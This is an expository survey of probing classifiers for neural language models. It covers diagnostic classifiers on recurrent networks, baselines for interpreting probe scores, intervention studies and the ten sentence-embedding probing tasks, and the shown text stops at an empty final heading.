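# Probing Neural Language Models: From Diagnostic Classifiers to BERTology

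## What a probing classifier is and which models were probed

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in its internal calculations. Networks that process language turn every word or sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and compute their output from these vectors. Nobody can tell whether a word is a noun or a verb by looking at the numbers, so researchers train a second, much smaller program, called a probing classifier or probe, to predict this from the vector alone. If the probe predicts well on words in new sentences, the vector carries information about the property.

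Probing became standard in natural language processing, the field that builds neural language models, between about 2016 and 2021. Early papers also use the terms "diagnostic classifiers" and "auxiliary prediction tasks". The networks of that time were tiny compared with the language models of 2026, and their scores are now only of historical interest, but it is still difficult to say what a probe's score means.

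### The procedure

A probe can be trained to predict parts of speech, the word classes such as noun, verb and determiner. The experimenter starts with a network already trained for another purpose, perhaps translation, and freezes its weights. The experimenter then runs a sentence through the network, such as "The professor recommended her student to the school," and records the vector that one of its layers (the successive stages of computation) produces for each word. This vector is the word's representation at that layer. It is paired with a label that a human annotator gave the word, such as singular noun for "professor" or past-tense verb for "recommended". Many thousands of sentences provide enough of these pairs to train the probe. Its score is the share of labels it predicts correctly in sentences it never trained on.

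In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) trained translation networks, whose vectors had 500 numbers each, on two million sentences from United Nations documents. They then trained a probe to predict part-of-speech tags, using 38,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, an English corpus with grammatical annotation. They tested the probe on about 54,000 words from other sentences.

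The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the representation h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and turns the result into one probability per label: softmax(Wh + b). Training adjusts W and b to give the correct labels high probability, and leaves the probed network unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Other researchers, including Belinkov and colleagues, add a hidden layer to the probe so that it can detect nonlinear patterns.

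*Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method (Belinkov, 2021), uses a compact notation. The original model f is trained on a dataset D_O to map an input x to an output y, and its layer l produces the representation f_l(x). The probe g is trained on a separate dataset D_P of labeled inputs to map f_l(x) to a property z, here the part of speech. Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). The score depends on the choice of probe and on both datasets as well as on f, although it can look like a fact about f alone.

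In information theory terms, training g amounts to estimating the mutual information I(z; h) between property and representation, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. The data processing inequality states that processing can't add information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). The raw text therefore holds at least as much information about its parts of speech as any complete layer does. (A single word's vector is different, because higher layers can add information from neighbouring words.) Yet Alain and Bengio, who worked on image recognition, found that probes do better on deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last layer they listed. They explain that a network rearranges information until a simple classifier can use it. As an illustration, they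 compare a picture of a lion with a dump of computer code, which contains more information but, unlike the picture, is no help to someone who has to run from the lion.

A probe measures how easy a property is to decode, whereas an ordinary classifier should predict as well as possible. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) draws this contrast and repeats a common worry that large probes may learn the task by themselves from the labels, in which case we learn little about the network from a high score.

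### The networks

The oldest representations in these studies are static embeddings, such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Each word in the vocabulary has a single vector, so "recommended" has the same vector in every sentence. The vector reflects which words tend to appear near that word. Word2vec, for instance, learns either to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. To represent a whole sentence, researchers often averaged the vectors of its words, which loses their order.

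A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it computes a new vector, its hidden state, from the previous state and the new word, so the state at "recommended" can reflect that "the professor" came before. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose information from many words back. The LSTM (long short-term memory) reduces this loss with gates, small learned switches that control what the network keeps, overwrites and passes on. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) works similarly but has fewer gates. Two LSTMs that read in opposite directions give every word a vector with context from both sides.

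Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s joined two recurrent networks, an encoder that turned the source sentence into vectors and a decoder that produced the translation from them. The decoder usually used attention, which let it draw on different source words at each step. Autoencoders and skip-thought models share this design, but an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, and a skip-thought model to produce the sentences before and after its input. In both cases, researchers could discard the decoder after training and use the encoder to make general-purpose sentence vectors.

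ELMo, which appeared in 2018, is trained on language modelling, the task of predicting words from their context. It combines an LSTM that predicts the next word with one that predicts the previous word. Its vectors are contextual embeddings, so "school" has a different vector in each sentence. BERT, which Google published later that year, is a Transformer, a network without recurrence in which each layer recomputes every word's vector from a weighted mix of all the words in the text. It learns by predicting words that the training procedure has hidden. The standard version has 12 layers and the large one has 24, so probing studies had many layers to compare. So many researchers examined BERT that their work became known as BERTology.

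### The linguistic labels

Part of speech is among the simplest properties that researchers looked for. Most of the others concern how words relate to each other, and the sentence about the professor contains examples of them all. A constituent is a group of words that forms a unit, such as "her student" or the longer "recommended her student to the school", but not "student to the". A dependency is a link between two words in which one, the head, governs the other. "Recommended" is the head of both "professor", its subject, and "student", its object.

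Semantic roles describe who does what to whom. In "the professor recommended the student", the professor is the agent and the student is the person recommended. Roles often match grammatical relations, but not always. In the passive "the student was recommended by the professor", the student is the subject, but the professor is still the agent. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, designed test sentences around such mismatches. In "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", the words "the school recommended" appear together although the school recommends nobody, so a classifier that relies on adjacent words makes mistakes.

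Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing. Here "her" most naturally refers to the professor, though grammatically it could also refer to another woman mentioned in an earlier sentence.

### What to compare a score with

Belinkov asks how to interpret a probing score of 87.8, which sounds good as a percentage of correct part-of-speech tags. Belinkov and colleagues report the same figure for layer 0 of a network that translates English into Russian, meaning the word vectors before the network adds any context. Their other results for the same task show that the figure means little by itself.

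| Source of the prediction | Correct tags (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on static embeddings | 87.06 |
| Probe on layer 0 of the translation network | 87.8 |
| List of each word's most frequent tag | 91.95 |
| Probe on layer 1 of the translation network | 92.1 |
| Network that learned tagging directly | 95.55 |

The weakest comparison is the majority baseline, which gives every word the most common label overall. No part of speech covers more than a modest share of English words, so 87.8% beats this baseline by a wide margin, but almost any classifier would. Belinkov and colleagues note that earlier work on translation networks had relied on this baseline.

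A lexical baseline, in which the probe receives only context-free word vectors, is harder to beat. Its score shows how much of the result the word's identity explains. Static embeddings score 87.06%, which reduces layer 0's advantage to less than one point. Giving each word its most common tag in the training data does better than either. It gets about 92% of the tags right, practically the same as layer 1, which uses context. Evidence that a network has learned more than each word's most common tag therefore has to come from the remaining cases, such as "recommended", which is a past tense in the example sentence and a participle in "a student recommended by the professor". Such comparisons are still used; for example, *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares probes for harmful requests with a classifier that receives only short word sequences.

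The same list can serve as an upper limit. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) probed static embeddings, which cannot distinguish two uses of a word like "put", so it used each word's most probable class as the approximate upper limit. For contextual representations, the list is closer to a lower limit, so their upper limit has to come from human performance, the best published system, or a network that learns the task directly, as in the last row of the table.

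An untrained baseline keeps the network's architecture but gives it random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes on an untrained LSTM got 93.7% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 89.9% for the list of most frequent tags and 97.0% for the best trained language model. Their explanation is that a random network still mixes each word with its neighbours, and a probe with plenty of labelled data can learn which mixtures go with which tag. To test this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words instead. These probes were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so the trained networks' better tagging cannot come merely from retaining information about neighbouring words.

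They also cut the probe's training data to 1%. The untrained network dropped to 74.5%, below the list at 81.8%, while the best language model still reached 94.8%. The advantage attributable to the network's training is therefore about three points in the first set-up and about twenty in this one, and the two differ mainly in how many examples the probe saw. Probes also work well on untrained networks in vision, at least on easy tasks. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across untrained layers.

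A property is therefore best called decodable only when a probe predicts it on unseen examples better than a suitable baseline does. A probe's score cannot show whether the network itself uses the property.

### Where the method came from

Before probing, researchers usually compared representations by plugging them into a larger system and measuring how well it performed its task, known as a downstream task, such as judging whether a review is favourable. Köhn objected that the score of a complex system, such as a parser, gives little insight into what the vectors contributed. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) made a similar complaint about sentence vectors in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, arguing that the comparison is coarse and leaves open what kind of information a vector contains. A system can also get a good downstream score by using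 a shortcut. Ettinger and colleagues cite SICK, a popular test of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, in which 86.4% of the contradictory pairs can be identified just by noticing a negation.

Machine translation gave researchers another reason to use probes. Older systems had separate components for tasks such as reordering words, so engineers knew where to look for each one. A neural system is one large network with no part reserved for grammar. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) therefore trained classifiers on the hidden states of a translation network to see what syntax it had learned.

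The first studies that fit the scheme date from 2015 and concern single words. Köhn trained linear classifiers on six kinds of static embedding, in seven languages, to predict properties such as a word's part of speech, case, tense and dependency label. Köhn chose linear classifiers because they divide the vector space into one convex region per class, so high accuracy also means that the nouns, for example, lie together in one region. All the embeddings did well on part of speech and less well on dependency labels. In the same year, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used regression to recover facts about the world, such as a country's population, from the vector of the country's name, with reasonable success.

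Work on probing sentence vectors followed in August 2016. Ettinger and colleagues likened their approach to neuroscience studies of language understanding that decode patterns of brain activity. Adi and colleagues tested whether vectors encode a sentence's length, its words and their order. They assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not in a useful form. Alain and Bengio proposed the same kind of measurement for vision models that October.

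In the years that followed, researchers also gathered evidence without trained classifiers. Some measured the geometry of the vectors directly, or the similarity between whole sets of representations. Others tested only the network's behaviour, for instance whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Researchers also ran interventions, in which they changed the internal vectors and observed the effect on the output. Survey writers then had to fit together results that did not always agree.

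## Controlled tests on recurrent networks: diagnostic classifiers

Besides predicting labels from an annotated corpus, a probe can test a hypothesis about how a network computes its answer, provided the hypothesis implies a definite value at every step. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) developed this use of probes and coined the term "diagnostic classifier". They studied how a network that reads one word at a time processes nested phrases, and they chose arithmetic because every phrase in it has an exact meaning.

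### Two ways to do nested arithmetic

The artificial language used by Hupkes and colleagues has words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus, and the two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so an expression with nine numbers is 33 words long. They mainly studied GRUs with 15 hidden units, whose linear output layer predicted the value of the expression from the last hidden state. They trained 20 of these GRUs on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and tested them on all lengths up to nine. Most of the GRUs also generalized to the lengths missing from their training, though their error grew slowly as expressions got longer.

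A program that reads such an expression from left to right could evaluate it in two ways. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the result so far and the operator before the bracket, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves them and combines the two results. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It never sets results aside, but it has to keep track of signs, because a minus in front of a bracket reverses the operators inside.

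The expression (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)) equals −1, and both strategies get there, but they hold different values on the way:

| Word just read | Recursive value | Cumulative value |
|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| three | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| seven | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| last bracket | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

After "three", a recursive program holds −1, the value of the innermost bracket. A cumulative program holds 6, because the minus after "five" turns "minus three" into "plus three".

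Hupkes and colleagues first looked for the strategy by plotting the activity of single units. Two units changed sharply whenever the program would have switched between adding and subtracting, but the plots could not show whether the network really computed this, and they would miss anything spread over several units. Plots had worked for another type of network, the TreeRNN, which receives the bracketing as part of its structure and therefore has to work recursively. Its vectors had only two dimensions, so the whole computation could be plotted. The TreeRNN projects the left and right numbers onto nearly perpendicular directions, adds them together with the operator, and squashes the sum back into a fixed range.

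To probe the best GRU, they calculated the values that the cumulative and recursive strategies would hold after every word, and trained a linear model to predict these values from the GRU's 15 activations. They kept the model linear so that it would read out information from the network without doing the arithmetic itself. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated with the cumulative values at r = 0.95 and with the recursive values at only 0.52. Another probe predicted whether the next number should be added or subtracted. It was right at least 98% of the time for expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% of the time for nine.

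The correlation of 0.52 is hard to interpret as evidence of partial recursion. Both strategies hold the same value at the beginning and end of an expression, so a network that kept only a running total would probably produce some correlation too. But a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly at predicting the number a language model was about to write, while two other types of probe reached about 92% on the same task. Hupkes and colleagues conclude only that a fully recursive strategy is unlikely.

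The cumulative strategy doesn't fit perfectly either. In a right-branching expression, such as (5 - (2 - (3 - 7))), all the brackets close at the end. A cumulative program should handle this well, because it has to retrieve an earlier sign only when a number follows a closing bracket. Yet both the probes and the GRUs did worse on right-branching expressions than on left-branching ones, such as (((5 - 2) - 3) - 7), where the probes did very well. This is possibly because each number in a left-branching expression takes the sign in front of it, so a network could ignore the brackets and still be right. The decoded values also drift at every word, whereas a cumulative program's total doesn't change when it reads brackets and operators. The GRU therefore seems to do something like the cumulative strategy, but more gradually.

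Even so, this test is more informative than predicting labels from a corpus. A probe can get most of its part-of-speech score from word identity alone, but it can infer almost nothing about the running total from the word "three". Both hypotheses are also tested on the same hidden states with the same kind of probe, so a more powerful probe should raise the scores for both. Experimenters can calculate correct values for as many new expressions as they need, without annotators. However, the test can't rule out a strategy that nobody thought of. It also doesn't show that the GRU relies on the decoded total, except at the last word, where the output layer computes the answer from that same state.

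### Following a subject to its verb

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied the method to English and also tested whether the model relies on the information the classifier finds. An English verb must agree with its subject, as in "the boy near the cars greets". The word "cars" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose grammatical number differs from the subject's. They studied an existing LSTM language model by Gulordava and colleagues, with two layers of 650 units, and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

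Each of the two layers has five components: a hidden state, a memory cell for longer storage, and the forget, input and output gates. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe on each of the ten components to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over all words, in percent, first for sentences in which the language model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, then for sentences in which it did the reverse.

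| Component | Layer 1, model right / wrong | Layer 2, model right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74 / 57 | 90 / 62 |
| Memory cell | 76 / 58 | 91 / 65 |
| Forget gate | 69 / 55 | 86 / 61 |
| Input gate | 68 / 56 | 86 / 60 |
| Output gate | 69 / 56 | 87 / 60 |

Number is easiest to decode from the second layer, especially from its memory cell and hidden state. The probes do much worse on sentences the model gets wrong, which suggests that the information they detect is related to the model's behaviour.

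Giulianelli and colleagues next tested whether the network encodes number in the same way throughout the sentence. They trained a separate probe at each position from subject to verb, then tested every probe at every other position, a design borrowed from neuroscience. A probe should work well at any position that shares the encoding it was trained on. Probes from the subject and the verb worked poorly at other positions, while probes from the words in between worked well at each other's positions. The network therefore seems to have a short-lived code for number around the subject and a more stable one for carrying it to the verb.

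When the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the classifier's accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor, and it fell below chance after the attractor. With only two possible answers, a score below chance suggests that the state now encodes the wrong number, perhaps the attractor's. Giulianelli and colleagues instead take it to mean that the information is gone.

Since the trouble began at the subject, they intervened there. They paused the network after the subject and applied probes to the hidden state and memory cell of both layers. They measured each probe's error L against the correct number, and shifted the activations a slightly in the direction that reduced it:

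a′ = a − 0.5 · ∂L/∂a

The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual, with its weights unchanged. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on original sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar but random words. The test set has only 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains amount to three original sentences and about 18 nonsense ones.

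One example is "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Without the nudge, the model gave "suggests" a log probability of −5.75 and the incorrect "suggest" a slightly higher −5.70. With the nudge, it gave "suggests" −5.69 and "suggest" −6.44. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed.

Moving the state along the direction that a probe found changes the network's choice of verb several words later, which is evidence that the direction has a causal influence. The gain doesn't amount to a better language model, because the nudge uses the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it works alone. Probes at later positions also became more accurate, even on gates that the nudge had not changed directly. The network therefore uses grammatical number as well as encoding it in a form that a probe can decode. Amnesic probing later tested whether models use a decodable property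 by removing the property instead of strengthening it.

### Two units for number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the same information in the same LSTM by ablation. They switched off each of the 1,300 units in turn by setting it to zero, and repeated the agreement test each time on sentences built from templates.

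Removing either of two units had an unusually large effect on accuracy. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to chance. Without unit 776, accuracy on the reverse pattern, "the boys near the car greet", fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones, and removing either made little difference when the verb came directly after the subject.

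The gates explain how one unit can hold on to number across several words. An LSTM updates the content C of a memory cell by the rule

C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · C̃_t

where f is the forget gate, i the input gate and C̃ the new candidate content. To store the number of a subject, a unit has to open its input gate at the subject, then keep i near 0 and f near 1 until the verb. Units 776 and 988 do roughly this.

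These gates need a signal from elsewhere in the network that marks where the subject's phrase ends. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues used a regression as a probe, predicting from all the hidden units how deeply each word sits in the sentence's grammatical tree (R² = 0.85). They then examined the units with the largest weights, the "syntax units". Activity in one of these, unit 1150, rises between subject and verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and drops right afterwards. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong and push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. Switching off all the syntax units together reduced accuracy on most of the test sets with an intervening noun, but the evidence for unit 1150's specific role comes from its timing and connections.

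A linear probe could also decode the subject's number from units other than 776 and 988, but only until the next noun, when it decoded that noun's number instead. These two sources resemble the stable and short-lived codes that Giulianelli and colleagues found. Just after the subject, a probe could succeed with either source, and only the ablation shows which one the network depends on over longer distances.

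### Agreement in Basque

English may be an easy case, since its verbs agree only with the subject. A Basque verb agrees with up to three nouns, word order is fairly free, and the common ending *-ak* can mark either a singular or a plural noun, depending on its role. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, trained a bidirectional LSTM on Basque Wikipedia to predict the grammatical number of each noun that a hidden verb agrees with. Its accuracy was 87.1% for subjects of transitive verbs, 93.8% for direct objects and subjects of intransitive verbs, and 98.0% for indirect objects. Earlier work on English had passed 99%. The 98.0% figure is misleading because only about 3.5% of the sentences have an indirect object, and the network detected just over half of them.

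Basque sentences often leave out the subject, which makes its number impossible to predict from grammar alone. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore designed a second task, in which a network had to restore case endings removed from the nouns, with the verbs left intact. They suspected that the network took a shortcut by linking each noun to the nearest verb. To test this, they trained a linear probe to predict from a word's hidden state whether the nearest verb really governed it. In sentences with the verb *da* ("is"), the probe was right 70.2% of the time when the network had restored the ending correctly and 56.2% when it had not. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.4%, so the evidence for the shortcut is slight, and they call it tentative.

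Other probes, with two hidden layers, recovered a noun's number 74.7% of the time and its case 69.7% of the time even when the network had restored the wrong ending. Probes of this size may compute part of the answer themselves, but the result suggests that a network can encode information and still fail to use it.

### Testing algorithms inside transformers

A transformer has no recurrence, so a hypothesis about its algorithm has to predict what each layer holds. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested four such hypotheses on models trained to predict the order of three or five objects after a series of shuffles. If a model applies the shuffles one at a time, the share of sequences that a probe can solve should grow linearly with depth. If it combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, the share should grow exponentially. They also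 checked each hypothesis by activation patching, copying internal states from one input's run into another's and observing the output.

The trained models matched the pairwise algorithm, or a variant that first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms, so a probe's result for one network may not hold for another trained on the same data. Li and colleagues add that such matches are necessary for a hypothesis to be true but don't prove it.

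*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) applied similar reasoning to small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The hypothesis was that they implement the inside-outside algorithm, which builds up possible phrases from the words and then uses the rest of the sentence to correct them. The evidence, all from probes, is that the most abstract phrases could be decoded from about the middle layer onwards and that predictions of the last word improved over the second half of the network, as the algorithm requires.

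Recent work has also revisited the hypothesis that networks solve expressions recursively. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a tiny transformer that solves the innermost brackets first and repeats until one value remains. After training on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, it solved longer ones perfectly, whereas the error of the 15-unit GRUs had grown with length. This strategy is not built into ordinary language models. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave LLaMA 3.2-3B expressions such as 2 * (3 + 4) and applied the model's output layer to its intermediate states. In 63.6% of the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result (7 in this example) was the top candidate at some layer.

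Researchers now often follow a probe with an interchange intervention. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines this as running a model on one input, replacing part of its state with the corresponding part from another input, and counting how often the output matches what the hypothesised algorithm would give after the same swap. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried this on the carries in multi-digit addition, using Olmo-3-7B, an open language model. Probes decoded the carries well, but a learned swap produced the predicted answer on only 12.5% of 64 test pairs for the final model and 1.6% for an earlier training stage. Direct patching never produced it. Dalton notes that the swaps may have targeted the wrong place, so the failures don't prove that the model doesn't use the carries.

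Darade and Thorat (2026) report a clearer negative result in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained small transformers to find digit D of a number N written in base B. The textbook formula is ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B (divide, round down, take the remainder), so a model might compute B^D first and then the quotient. Linear probes at the position of D predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96, which seemed to confirm this, but both values were already fairly decodable before training.

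Darade and Thorat then replaced the vectors that the output positions read from the position of D with the corresponding vectors from another input, the donor. If the output positions read the quotient from there, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer. It never did, while a donor with a different D changed the answer to the donor's in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore read only D from that position, although a probe there can decode the quotient almost perfectly. The model may still compute a quotient at the output positions, since Darade and Thorat did not analyze the computation there.

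## Classifiers trained on whole-sentence vectors

A probe can track a piece of information from word to word in a recurrent network. But many applications in the mid-2010s kept only a single vector for the whole sentence, so they couldn't use any information missing from that vector. Adi and colleagues therefore tested how much information about a sentence its vector retains.

### Length, words and order

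Adi and colleagues took 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used 150,000 of them to train probes with one hidden layer. In the length task, the probe predicts from the sentence vector which of eight length ranges the sentence falls in, from 5–8 words to 34–70. Always choosing the most common range gives 20.1% accuracy.

In the word-content task, the probe receives a sentence vector and a word vector, and predicts whether the sentence contains the word. The positive examples are random words from each sentence. Drawing the negative examples from the whole corpus led the probes to memorise which words were usually positive and ignore the sentence, so Adi and colleagues used only negative words that were positive examples for other sentences.

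In the word-order task, the probe receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicts which word comes first. Random guessing achieves 50% accuracy on this task and on the word-content task.

"Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks" compared two types of encoder, with vectors of 100 to 1,000 dimensions. One averaged the word2vec vectors of the words in a sentence, and the other was an LSTM autoencoder. Classifiers predicting sentence length were 82% to 87% accurate on the LSTM's vectors, once these had enough dimensions, and 45% to 65% accurate on the averaged vectors. On word order, accuracy reached 91% with the best LSTM and 70% with averaging. On whether a sentence contained a given word, averaging beat the LSTM by a wide margin at 100 and 300 dimensions.

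The LSTM's word-content score peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell, although the full autoencoder kept getting better at reproducing sentences. Adi and colleagues suspect that a strong decoder can fill in many words by itself, so the encoder needs to store fewer of them.

Probes trained on averaged word vectors did much better than chance on both word order and sentence length, which is surprising because averaging discards the order of the words and divides by their number.

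### How an average reveals length

The explanation for length is mostly statistical. Suppose the n words of a sentence have independent vectors w₁, …, wₙ with mean zero and expected squared norm σ² (the norm is a vector's length in space). The sentence vector is s = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n, so

E‖s‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[wᵢ · wⱼ] = (1/n²) · nσ² = σ²/n

The dot products between different words' vectors are zero on average, so only the n products of a vector with itself contribute to the expected squared norm. The typical norm is therefore about σ/√n. Going from 5 words to 20 halves it, but going from 20 to 25 reduces it by only 11%, so the lengths of longer sentences are harder to tell apart by norm.

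Adi and colleagues found that the norm of their averages fell as sentences got longer. They also found that replacing every word with a random one from the dictionary lowered the length score only slightly, so the probe can't have relied mainly on words typical of long sentences.

If the word vectors have a nonzero mean μ, the formula becomes E‖s‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ²/n, where σ² is now the expected squared distance from μ. When μ is large, the norm hardly changes with sentence length. Klubička and Kelleher (2022) point out in *Probing with Noise* that the argument doesn't apply to BERT because its values are not centred on zero.

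They tested what the norm contributes by randomising either the norm or the direction of each vector while preserving the other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the length probe for averaged GloVe vectors scored 0.948 on the intact vectors, 0.548 with only the norm preserved, and 0.938 with only the direction preserved. The norm carries information about length, but randomising it barely lowers the probe's score. This may be because the average of a long sentence lies closer to μ, so its direction also depends on length.

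In BERT, the norm (length) of a sentence's vector carries a little information about whether the sentence is odd. Sentences with two swapped words, or with one word that doesn't fit, tend to have shorter vectors. When only the norm was preserved, probes for these two properties scored 0.556 and 0.527. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare embeddings, ignores the norm and so loses this information.

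### Where the word-order score came from

Adi and colleagues suspected that the probe for the averaged vectors had learned which words usually come first in English. They retrained without the sentence vector, using only the two word vectors. The averaged model's score fell by only about three points, and the LSTM's fell much further. Most of the averaged model's 70% therefore came from general word-order statistics. The other three points may come from words elsewhere in the sentence that make one order more likely.

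They also shuffled the words of every sentence and repeated all the tests. Shuffling does not change the averages, so their scores for length and content stayed the same, but their order score fell to chance. The LSTM did almost as well as before on all three tasks, although it had been trained only on normal sentences. However, its decoder's BLEU score, which measures how closely the output matches the original sentence, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. It seems that the encoder can store almost any sequence of words, and that most of what the autoencoder learned about English is in the discarded decoder.

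Skip-thought vectors depend more on normal word order. Shuffling the words reduced their score on the length task from 82.1% to 68.2%, with smaller losses on the other two tasks.

### Who did what to whom

Ettinger and colleagues wanted to test composition, the process of building a sentence's meaning from its parts, which takes more than knowing the words and their order. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a probe on 1,000 sentences containing the word "school" to predict whether the school was the agent or was on the receiving end of the action. Two kinds of averaged word vectors scored about 48%, which is chance level, while skip-thought vectors scored 91%. But the sentences varied only between active and passive, and the researchers acknowledged that a fairly simple word-order rule could solve the task.

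In a follow-up, *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) made such rules much less useful. They wrote a program that generates sentences with varied structures, such as "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". The probe had to predict whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb, and the noun–verb pairs in the test never appeared in training. They checked the data with averaged word vectors, which can beat chance on such a task only if the words themselves reveal the answer. These vectors scored 51.3% on agents and 55.0% on word order, far below the 70% on natural sentences.

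On this harder test, skip-thought vectors identified agents only 62–63% of the time. InferSent, an encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 50.1%, although probes recovered word order from its vectors with 86.4% accuracy. Probes can therefore decode the order of two words from some vectors that reveal almost nothing about who did what.

Negation was much easier. Given a sentence with two verbs, one of them negated, the probe had to decide whether a particular verb was the negated one. InferSent scored 97.2%, even though adverbs often separated "not" from its verb. Ettinger and colleagues think the encoders link a negation to the next verb. A version of skip-thought that also reads backwards scored only 74.7%, perhaps because its backward half reads the verb before the negation, or because its two halves are smaller.

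### Ten tasks for any encoder

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) turned these scattered tests into a standard set of ten. The probe receives only the sentence vector, so it can't get the answer from extra word vectors as it did in the word-order task. Each task has 100,000 training sentences from a corpus of books and 10,000 test sentences.

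Two tasks test for surface properties of the sentence. In one, the probe predicts the sentence's length. In the other, it predicts which of 1,000 medium-frequency words the sentence contains, where each sentence contains exactly one of them.

Three tasks concern syntax. In "bigram shift", the probe detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?" In "top constituents", it predicts the sequence of the sentence's largest constituents, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. In "tree depth", it predicts the number of levels in the sentence's grammatical tree. Long sentences usually have deeper trees, so Conneau and colleagues chose sentences in which depth and length were unrelated. The control worked, since a classifier given only the length scored 18.1% on tree depth, compared with 17.9% for always giving the most common answer.

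They call the other five tasks semantic, but admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. In three of them, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject, or the number of its object. The target words in the test never serve as targets in training, so memorising that "dogs" is plural doesn't help. In "semantic odd man out", the probe detects whether a noun or verb has been replaced, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where "spoonful" replaced "ploy". The new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as common as the original pairs, so the probe can't simply look for rare combinations. In "coordination inversion", the probe detects whether two joined clauses have been swapped, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

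Conneau and colleagues tested three architectures. Two were bidirectional LSTMs, one using the last hidden state as the sentence vector and the other taking the highest value of each dimension over all the words. The third was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in stages. They trained each architecture separately to translate into French, German or Finnish, reproduce its input, write out the sentence's parse tree, predict the next sentence, or judge whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). They also tested each one with random weights.

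The table gives some of their results, in percent correct. All the trained and untrained encoders in it are LSTMs with max pooling.

| Encoder | Length | Word content | Tree depth | Subject number | Odd man out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged fastText vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 37.1 | 82.1 | 54.2 |
| Untrained | 73.3 | 88.8 | 46.2 | 85.8 | 73.3 |
| Autoencoder | 99.1 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 87.0 | 73.4 |
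| Translation into French | 80.1 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 90.3 | 73.2 |
| Natural language inference | 71.7 | 87.3 | 41.6 | 80.7 | 62.1 |
| Parse trees | 93.3 | 10.3 | 63.8 | 95.1 | 73.2 |
| Estimated human limit | 100 | 100 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 81.2 |

### Reading the scores

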